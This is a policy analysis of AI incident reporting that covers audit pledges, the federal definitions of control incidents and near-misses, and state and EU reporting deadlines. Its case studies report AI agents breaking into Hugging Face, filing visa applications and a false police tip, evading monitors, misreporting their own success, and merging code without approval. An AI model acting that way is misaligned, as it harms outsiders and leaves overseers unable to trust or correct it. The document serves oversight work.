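This is a fair answer to fraud and crime, but it doesn't really deal with a weak audit, which is legal, or with a company that leaves the accord. Leaving would embarrass an executive who signed next to the president, and that may be enough to keep companies in while Trump is paying attention. But it would be easier for a company to stay and do the minimum. The working group could address this by asking the companies to agree on what an audit must cover, which would fit the regular meetings on standards they have already promised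 to hold.

### What would show that a company has kept its word

By 31 December, each company should be able to name the head of its internal team and say whom that person reports to. A team that reports to the executive in charge of launching models is much weaker than one that can go directly to the board. It would also help to know how many people work on the team full time, because a company could otherwise give new titles to a few people who are busy with other work.

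The minimum evidence that a company has hired an external auditor is the auditor's name. Better evidence would be a summary of the contract that says whether the auditor can test models the company uses internally but hasn't released, whether it can see the logs of past incidents, what other work it does for the company, and when its report is due. If a company won't name its auditor, outsiders can't tell whether the audit is serious, token, or nonexistent.

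The plan for technical controls should be the easiest to check, since the companies agreed to announce it. According to the Jerusalem Post, the controls would monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep the models out of systems they shouldn't access. A useful plan would include dates and testable commitments, such as "by March, no agent under evaluation can reach the internet unless a named employee has approved it". A general statement about safety would technically count as an announcement, but it would give outsiders little information.

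The internal standards due on 31 January are harder to judge, because a company can have standards without showing them to anybody. Publishing them, perhaps without details that would help attackers, would let outsiders judge them. Otherwise, the auditor could publicly confirm that the standards exist and that staff follow them. Comparing the six companies' standards would also be useful, because "minimum" doesn't mean much if one company requires an alarm within minutes and another within a week.

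The evidence for the board committee would be the date of its meeting, the names of the directors and what they reviewed. The directors' independence also needs scrutiny, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and even directors with no other ties to the company owe him their seats. An auditor hired at the end of December will have had about a month by the time the committee meets, and may have nothing to report. In that case the directors will be judging compliance mainly from what the company's own staff tell them, and the meeting after the first audit will be more informative.

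## Deciding what counts as an AI incident

On 9 October 2026, six days before it adopted its charter, the task force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which does not define an incident. A company could take "incidents" to mean only break-ins, or to include every time a user tricks a chatbot into swearing. Michael has the same problem with the reporting system he is supposed to build, because the White House's list of what it should pick up ends with the open-ended "other issues".

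The right definition of an AI incident depends on what the reports are for. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) wants policymakers to tie the rules on reporting cyberattacks to their public purposes, and the same advice suits AI. The task force seems to want both to warn targets such as hospitals about ongoing attacks and to learn which safeguards keep failing. Officials need only a few urgent reports for the warnings, but many more to study the safeguards, including some about events that hurt nobody.

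### The agencies' definitions

NIST, NSA and CISA published the closest thing to an official federal definition of an AI incident on 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards and houses the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test their models.

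The document has ten voluntary practices, which run from preparing for an incident to notifying the government and informing the public. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to Hale (2026) in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, the practices matter especially for models that a developer hasn't released yet or is running with reduced safeguards.

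The agencies use three terms:

- **Control incident.** One or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The actions compromise limits that the operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use.
- **Near-miss.** An event did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.
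- **Cybersecurity incident.** This definition comes from existing federal law. An event actually or imminently endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, for instance by exposing data or shutting the system down. Breaking the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy also counts, as does an imminent threat to do so.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up disk space in one folder. If the agent wipes the company's backups instead, that is a control incident. If it tries to wipe them and a permission check stops it, that is probably a near-miss. If a hacker logs in with a stolen password and wipes the backups, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

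The older definition fits the burglar much better than the agent, because the burglar has no right to be on the system, whereas the company gave the agent a login. Anthropic and Microsoft had both argued in filings to NIST, summarized by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), that existing definitions don't fit an agent that has authorization and causes harm anyway.

The agencies separate the two kinds of incident mainly by whether an AI system is the source of the problem, as in a control incident, or a system or some information is the target, as in a cybersecurity incident. An agent can therefore cause both at once by breaking into another company's servers. It can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by moving money or contacting strangers without permission.

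The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if it came from neither the operator nor an adversary. They don't treat a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker's hidden text counts as an instruction. They treat a backdoored model, which somebody has secretly built to misbehave on cue, the same way. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. After an attack, investigators look for the attacker and how they got in, but when nobody directed the agent, they have to look at its training and the limits its operator set.

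An event can be a control incident even if nobody outside the developer is harmed or notices it, although the damage affects how severe it is. Some other definitions set a much higher bar. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and the consequences could be catastrophic. Wiping one company's backups would be far too minor to qualify.

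Because the bar is low, deciding what counts as an incident depends heavily on the word "significant", and the agencies have not yet said how to measure it. They list severity scores as future work and ask each organization to write its own criteria in the meantime. Two developers could therefore follow the practices faithfully and still reach different conclusions about the same event.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

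In the summer of 2026, during a security evaluation run by OpenAI researchers, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download. No outside attacker was steering the agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that the researchers had too few safeguards to stop their models from compromising another company's systems.

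OpenAI called the case a "significant security incident", PBS reported. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar to Anthropic, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at the center of the breach and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The letter asked whether Anthropic would do the same. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

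The immediate harm was the intrusion itself, but the potential harm was larger. Many developers build on files they download from Hugging Face, so an intruder who tampered with those files could affect people who had never dealt with OpenAI. A definition based only on actual damage would leave out this risk.

The public learned about the summer's incidents from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI developers, breached companies and government testers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by the AI governance think tank GovAI. Mandatory reporting contributed little. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's law counts a loss of control over a model, for instance, only if it causes death or bodily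 injury.

I would be easy to conclude that California simply set its threshold too high.

But a broader definition would not have been enough by itself, because some developers did not know what their own agents had done. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found three cases of unauthorized access, or about one in 47,000 tests. Whatever the definition, someone has to search the logs for events that fit it before a company can report them.

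### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the other case. Anthropic wanted a test model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy didn't load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and sent in the genuine form there. The model filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 more in August.

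Anthropic discovered the problem in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October and the task force on 9 October, and published a report the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behavior, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company did not name the affected organizations, partly because they had asked it not to. A State Department official gave Axios the dates and the number of applications.

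The State Department processed none of the applications, and the official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier. The task force described the same cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

"Fraudulent" seems a poor description of the visa case, since fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and the model was apparently trying to finish a task after a page failed to load. The task force still had reason to take the case seriously, because another agent making the same mistake might file a complete application, or a tax return in a real person's name. With a neutral term like "control incident", a company and the government can agree on what happened before they argue about blame.

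In another case from Anthropic's report, a model used an ordinary web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). No computer system was in danger, but a detective could have wasted days on the tip. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

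### Sorting five events

The table applies the agencies' definitions to these two cases and three common types of event. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Event | Is the AI system the source or the target? | Did an adversary direct it? | Was anyone outside the developer affected? | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
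| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Source | No | Yes | Control incident and cybersecurity incident |
| Anthropic's test model files visa applications | Source | No | Yes, slightly | Control incident |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Target of the trick, then source of the harmful answer | Yes, the user | Depends on what the user does next | Misuse; not a control incident |
| A prompt injection makes an agent leak its user's email | Target of the trick, then source of the leak | Yes, whoever hid the instructions | Yes, the user | Cybersecurity incident |
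| A thief copies a model's weights | Target | Yes, the thief | Not at first | Cybersecurity incident |

The categories overlap more than they appear to in the table. Hugging Face and OpenAI could each file a truthful report about the same break-in, one as the victim of a cybersecurity incident and the other as the operator in a control incident. Officials would need to match the two reports, or they would count one event twice and might consider only one company's account of it.

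The visa case could also belong in both categories. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of acceptable-use policies, and a government website may well prohibit false applications. Read literally, that part of the definition would also cover almost every jailbreak, because AI developers' usage policies generally forbid them. Michael's committee should probably narrow it if they borrow it.

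An agent could copy its own weights to an outside server without any thief, which would be a very serious control incident rather than weight theft. The agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could do this. People can also misuse a model without stealing it. In spring 2026, a few contractors gained access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A developer can close an account that quickly but cannot take back stolen weights, so a form with a single box for "breach" would hide the most important difference between unauthorized access and weight theft.

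It can also be hard to say what an agent's operator instructed. Testers often tell a model to hack a practice target, and if it hacks a real company instead, it has done the kind of task they asked for but on a target they didn't intend. The agencies' definition handles this reasonably well because it refers to the intended scope of the task, which doesn't include a real company.

A developer's explanation of an incident can change as it learns more. In July, Anthropic attributed its three hacking cases to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic had also found problems with the models themselves, which had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a task. Because later findings like these can point to a faulty model as well as a faulty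 setup, a reporting system should let companies file early and correct the category later.

It also isn't always obvious who the operator is. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The testers were the operator, but Anthropic had built the model and was better placed to change it. If only operators have to report incidents, the developer may hear about a flaw in its model late or not at all.

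NIST staff have proposed a project for each side of this divide, one on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. Future work includes updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Separate projects make sense for writing guidance, but a prompt injection that makes an agent attack a hospital would fall under both.

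### Which jailbreaks to report

The White House included jailbreaks in its description of Michael's system but didn't specify which ones, so the description could cover all of them. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million daily users succeeded with a jailbreak, the company would have to file 10,000 reports a day. Most would concern rude jokes and forbidden song lyrics, and officials would soon stop reading the reports.

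Reporting only jailbreaks that enable serious harm would avoid a flood of reports, but a company would have to predict what each method could do. A method first used to make a chatbot produce insults may also get it to answer questions about pathogens. If the company considers only the insults and doesn't report the method, the government gets no warning.

The government has already treated one alleged jailbreak as a matter of national security. In June 2026, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a method of getting around their safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all users, saying this was the only way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become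 less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. A broad rule has this drawback because a company that expects to have its product taken off the market if it reports a serious jailbreak has a reason to avoid classifying jailbreaks as serious.

A sensible compromise would be for companies to report methods instead of attempts. A company would report promptly once it had confirmed that a method defeats safeguards in a few listed areas, such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, even if nobody had used the method to do harm. It would also report any user who had obtained substantial help with such a project. Everything else could go into a periodic count, which would still show a sudden rise. The government has to write the list, because a company that decides for itself what counts as "serious" can avoid most reporting by defining the word narrowly.

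The word "jailbreak" is also too narrow for what the government presumably wants to know, because a user with bad intentions may never need one. In September, Anthropic published a report on people who had tried to misuse Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance, weapons and other purposes. One example involved a request for help with a grant application to study the chikungunya virus, according to The National (2026). A rule that covered only defeated safeguards could miss a case like this, because a grant application looks like ordinary science. It would be better to ask what the user was trying to do and how much the model helped.

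### Whether near-misses count

The agencies include near-misses in their voluntary practices, and Hoefer notes that the document provides channels for sharing them with NIST, the NSA and CISA. GovAI would make reporting them mandatory. It also wants reporting rules to cover training, testing and a developer's internal use of its models, where the summer's best-known cases happened.

The argument for including near-misses is that they are presumably more common than serious incidents, which are rare. If five developers each see an agent probe the same weak point in a popular testing tool, none of them may think it important, but an official who reads all five reports can warn the tool's other users before an agent gets out. Casar's letter to Anthropic shows what is lost without such records. In it, he asked whether anybody had noticed unexpected network traffic leaving the test environments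 before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for checking the logs. His office had to ask a second time because Anthropic's first response had not addressed this.

Near-misses may be extremely common. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses. If an agent tries to reach the internet 400 times in one night and a gateway blocks every attempt, that could count as 400 near-misses, as one, or as none because the gateway worked. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't settle the count, because almost anything an agent tries is foreseeable to engineers who have read the agencies' advice.

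One possible test is what was left to stop the agent. If the gateway was the last barrier, or if the agent failed only because of luck, the developer should report the event promptly. If several other barriers remained, a line in a quarterly summary would be enough. All 400 attempts would then be a single entry that states their number. This rule would miss some early signs, but the summaries would show patterns that build up slowly.

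Mandatory reports could also discourage developers from looking for near-misses. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more of them than a careless one, so readers who compare the totals may wrongly conclude that the careful company is less safe. Officials should therefore publish near-miss figures only alongside some measure of how much testing and monitoring each company does.

### Open models and ordinary agents

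The federal practices mostly concern a few developers with very capable models. Matias and Zhang argue that this focus leaves out much of the danger. Their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, responds to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They think such thresholds can't account for agents, because what an agent can do also depends on its tools, its freedom to act and where it is used. A modest model with access to a hospital's medication orders may be more dangerous than a much more capable one that can only chat.

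Anthropic's false murder tip supports them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that was by then far behind the frontier, sent the tip and needed only a web form to do it.

Open models create a different problem because their developers usually can't see how people use them. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In a real outbreak, the model's developer might learn about the worm from the news. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents.

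The case against covering everyone is mostly about the number of incidents. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. Several of these actions arguably fit the agencies' definition of a control incident. At a rate of 2%, a product with a million sessions a day would have about 20,000 cases of serious monitor evasion daily.

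Small businesses would also bear much of the burden of having to report every mistake an AI agent makes. A florist whose booking agent double-books a wedding has no security staff, and filing a federal report would not help the customer. Such a requirement would be the kind of overregulation the task force is supposed to prevent.

But these products shouldn't be left out completely, because so many people already use them. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's Muse agents reached more than four million people soon after their release in September. A reasonable compromise would set a different threshold for each kind of reporter. Frontier developers would report control incidents and the more serious near-misses, because they have the staff and the logs to do so. Companies that sell agents to many customers would report serious harm to outsiders and any failure that recurs across customers. A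 small business would report only serious harm, such as an agent exposing patients' records or disrupting an essential service, and a short form should be enough.

This would still miss an attacker who runs an open model at home, since the attacker won't file a report. The government will have to learn about those cases from the victims.

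## How AI companies report incidents, and how fast

In October the task force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents "immediately" and move quickly to repair any harm, and warned them against "delayed notification". Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the demand includes no starting point for measuring delay. A company could count from when its agent misbehaves, when an employee notices, or when its lawyers agree that the incident is reportable, and these can be months apart.

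Officials had reason to be impatient. CEPA's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article from a foreign policy think tank, reports that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

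No federal law clearly requires companies to report cases like these, so the task force is demanding something it can't easily compel.

### What is known of the federal protocol

Emil Michael's committee has to turn the demand into a procedure. When the task force met again on 12 November, Michael discussed progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. The administration has not announced a finished protocol since. None of the five deadlines that companies accepted on 3 December, listed in The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), covers incident reporting.

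A developer that finds a runaway agent has therefore been ordered to report it but has no official form for doing so. It could use the voluntary channels that NIST, the NSA and CISA offered in their October guidance, but the agencies designed those for agents that overstep their limits, and the White House wants other kinds of events reported too.

Officials haven't said who will receive the reports. The Pentagon is one candidate, because Michael works there and the NSA belongs to it. The Commerce Department, which already tests models, is another. A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports to Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office.

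CISA seems a natural choice to receive these reports, since it already warns hospitals and utilities about attacks. But Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted the day after Trump's announcement that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The best arrangement is probably a single point of contact, staffed day and night, that passes each report to the agencies that need it. Otherwise companies have to guess whom to tell, and they may guess badly, as happened in the Australian case.

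The trigger for reporting is also unsettled. The White House hasn't defined an incident, and Michael still has to decide how sure a company must be before it reports. Suppose an alarm shows that an agent has sent 40 requests to an unknown server. Engineers might need two days to find out whether the agent broke in or just downloaded a public file. The company would have to send an "early warning" before they know, so the government would receive some false alarms and would have to accept them without complaint.

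A full technical account can come later, so that first warning could give only the model involved, what it seems to have done, whether it is still running, who might be affected, and a phone number. California's law requires little more. Its official form must cover the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

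Confidentiality is harder to settle. A useful report may describe an unpatched security hole or name a victim who would rather stay anonymous. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when the company knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. The administration has not announced any confidentiality terms. Some secrecy is reasonable while a hole remains unpatched. But if the government never publishes anything, outsiders won't be able to tell whether companies are reporting or whether anyone reads what they send.

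Incident reporting will probably be legally voluntary, even though the October statement uses the word "must". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. But in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael promised to use a range of executive tools, including limits on exports, against companies that don't cooperate. A company therefore can't tell whether a late report would lead to a phone call or the loss of its foreign customers. A published deadline with a known fine would be clearer and less frightening for companies.

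### From the first alarm to the last repair

Whatever form the protocol takes, a company has to do roughly six things: detect the incident, preserve the evidence, send a first notice, warn the people affected, find the cause, and follow up.

**Detection.** A company can monitor its agents with software that raises an alarm during a run, have people read samples of the logs afterwards, or do both. Sensitive alarms catch more, but engineers who get 300 false alarms a day soon stop looking at them. A more common problem is that nobody is monitoring the agents at all. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warned in July that developers may lack the monitoring to notice when their models do real harm, and Anthropic's belated search of its test records supported this warning.

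Outsiders sometimes notice a breakout before the company does, and they find jailbreaks companies missed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in two of four frontier models. The article argues that developers need to give researchers effective ways to report such flaws.

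MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration of such a channel, FLARE-AI. Its developers tried out their ideas with hundreds of testers at the hacker conference DEF CON. Descriptions of Michael's system so far mention only reports from AI companies. Letting researchers use it too would improve it with little extra work, although somebody would have to sort their reports.

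**Preserving evidence.** Investigators will want the instructions the agent received, every command it ran, the replies it got, its network traffic and the exact version of the model. Responders face a difficult choice in the first few minutes, because switching off the machine stops the agent but may erase data held only in memory, while leaving it connected puts other people's systems at risk. Disconnecting the machine from the network and then copying everything is usually a good compromise.

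If a company routinely deletes test logs after 30 days and takes 60 days to notice an incident, the logs it needs for an investigation will be gone. An agent with broad permissions might also change the logs, which is one reason the October guidance calls for tamper-resistant ones.

**First notice.** The sooner a company reports an incident, the more likely its notice is to contain errors. Companies tend to wait too long because there is always something left to investigate. OpenAI later apologized to Australia and, according to CEPA, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Marking a notice "provisional" solves most of this problem, provided officials don't punish companies for honest corrections.

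**Warning those affected.** *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors". What is actionable depends on who receives it. A police department that has received a false tip needs to know which tip to ignore. A company whose servers an agent has entered needs to know when it happened, which accounts the agent used and which files it touched, preferably within hours.

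The developer is usually best placed to warn victims because it has the logs. The government can help when the same weakness exists elsewhere, because it can warn organizations the developer has never heard of. A company that concentrates on its regulators and its press statement may tell victims last. Anthropic at least got the order right in October, when it told the Philadelphia police and the State Department before it told the task force.

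**Finding the cause.** A company can investigate an incident itself or let outsiders do it. Its own engineers can start faster and know the system, but they may stop at the first convenient explanation. Anthropic's first explanation of its hacking cases, for instance, left out the problems in its models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. GovAI welcomes the lessons from such voluntary investigations but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

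The October guidance calls for an after-action report and for stronger controls before the affected systems go back into operation. The company must decide how long to keep them switched off, which is expensive if it delays a training run or a product launch. A company can easily promise a repair that no one ever tests. An outside auditor could rerun the original test a month later to see whether the agent still gets out.

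Companies have started to write their own reporting procedures. When OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in September, it also revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The framework is a useful model for Michael's committee, but a company can change its own framework at any time.

### The deadlines in state and European law

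AI developers already face, or soon will, deadlines for reporting incidents under state and European Union law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Rule | Deadline | What has to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases requires death, injury or catastrophic harm |
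| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Essentially the same as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Essentially the same as in California |
| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment |

New York and Illinois require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The difference may be small in practice, because the deadlines apply only to events that meet the states' definitions, and CEPA judges that no breakout so far has clearly met them.

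California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, and that date can be disputed. A company might learn that its agent got into a clinic's network but find out only three weeks later that a patient was hurt, which is what made the event qualify. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also starting the period when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

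The European law sets no fixed deadline in days, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved in an incident. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is a better design than a single deadline because companies report a little information quickly and give the full explanation later.

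Under California's law, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they must send the 24-hour warning to whichever police or public safety agency is appropriate to the danger. The state exempts the reports from public records requests but requires the emergency office to publish anonymized summaries from 2027. New York has assigned oversight of developers to an office in its financial regulator. European reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

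The penalties differ even more. In California, a large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. A company of that size could treat California's fine as a minor expense, though it would still have to explain the lawsuit to its customers.

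Michael's protocol could replace some of these reports. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rule, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict and has a similar purpose. Developers could then follow the federal standard without filing separately in California. The task force could use this provision to reduce paperwork without conflict with the states, but a vague protocol wouldn't qualify.

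### Why the Hugging Face breach was reportable in Brussels but not in Sacramento

The text of SB 53 makes it easy to see why California officials thought the breach fell below their threshold. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
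3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behavior.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. Only the fourth could arguably apply, because it requires no injury. But breaking into another company's servers isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI, and a prosecutor would also have to show that catastrophic risk increased.

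*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded within weeks of the breach that the law needs better requirements for sharing information. The public learned of this breach quickly because Hugging Face, the victim, noticed it and both companies chose to disclose it, Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July. A smaller victim might not have noticed the breach at all.

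OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it isn't clear that it had to. As CEPA explains, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach either, since it led to no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which lists such breaches, and it presumably chose to report even if it didn't have to, rather than risk a dispute with a regulator that can fine it a share of its revenue.

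The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Officials thus got a report and a reason to ask for more under Europe's loosely worded rule, but neither under California's more exact one. The loose wording also means that companies can't know in advance what will satisfy the AI Office.

California's SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence, according to *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so the law relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose what they find while the state checks their claims. If the year's best-known breakout produces no mandatory report, the reporting requirement isn't generating much evidence.

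Singer and colleagues still regard SB 53 as a critical first step. They want California to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents, and they list the triage of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. One of them has since joined the office that receives the reports. The study suggests that the federal government could easily learn from California's experience, and the obvious lesson is that Michael's threshold should be lower than California's.

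### The Philadelphia tip

How quickly a company appears to report an incident depends heavily on when you start counting, as the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police shows. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), police said Anthropic told them the model was running a test on randomly selected websites when it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com and its public tip form.

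Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic AI on 18 July, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which also cites a report that the tip didn't seem to divert police resources. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police, who had gone 81 days without knowing that an AI had made up the tip, criticized the company for the delay.

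None of the laws in the table would have required a report, because the tip hurt nobody. Suppose that it had qualified anyway, and that Anthropic detected it on 25 September. (The real date could be several days earlier or later.) The deadlines would have been as follows:

| Time allowed | Counting from the tip | Counting from detection |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California, imminent danger) | 19 July | 26 September |
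| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 21 July | 28 September |
| 5 days (EU code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 23 July | 30 September |
| 15 days (California's ordinary limit, and the longest in the EU code) | 2 August | 10 October |

Anthropic's notice on 7 October would have met the 15-day limit and missed the shorter ones, so the choice of deadline matters somewhat. But all the real rules count from some form of discovery, and on these dates Anthropic discovered nothing until 69 of the 81 days had passed. Even an immediate report on discovery would have left the police uninformed for more than two months.

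A hypothetical company that detects the tip on 25 September, as in the example, and reports it within 24 hours tells the police by 26 September. Another that reads its test logs every week, finds the tip on 25 July and takes the full 15 days to report it tells them by 9 August, 48 days earlier. For incidents that nobody outside the company notices, a rule about checking logs could do more good than any reporting deadline.

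Counting the reporting deadline from the event itself would be unfair, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. Any company that discovered an incident after the deadline would already be breaking the law, so companies would have a strong reason to stop looking. US health privacy rules offer a compromise. They treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day it knew, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so it can't delay the deadline by ignoring its alarms.

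Applying that rule to AI would lead to arguments about what diligence requires, because the field has no settled practice for monitoring agents. A fixed interval for reviewing logs would be cruder but easier to check. It could be short for agents with live internet access and much longer for models that can't reach any outside system. Hoefer also points out that the Philadelphia case has at least three different clocks. A report form should include the dates of the event, its detection and each notice, so that officials can see which gap is long.

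### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on incident reporting in September, before the task force existed. It addresses the gaps in state and European rules, but most of it would suit a federal protocol equally well. The seven recommendations are:

1. Make companies report near-misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
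4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbors, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

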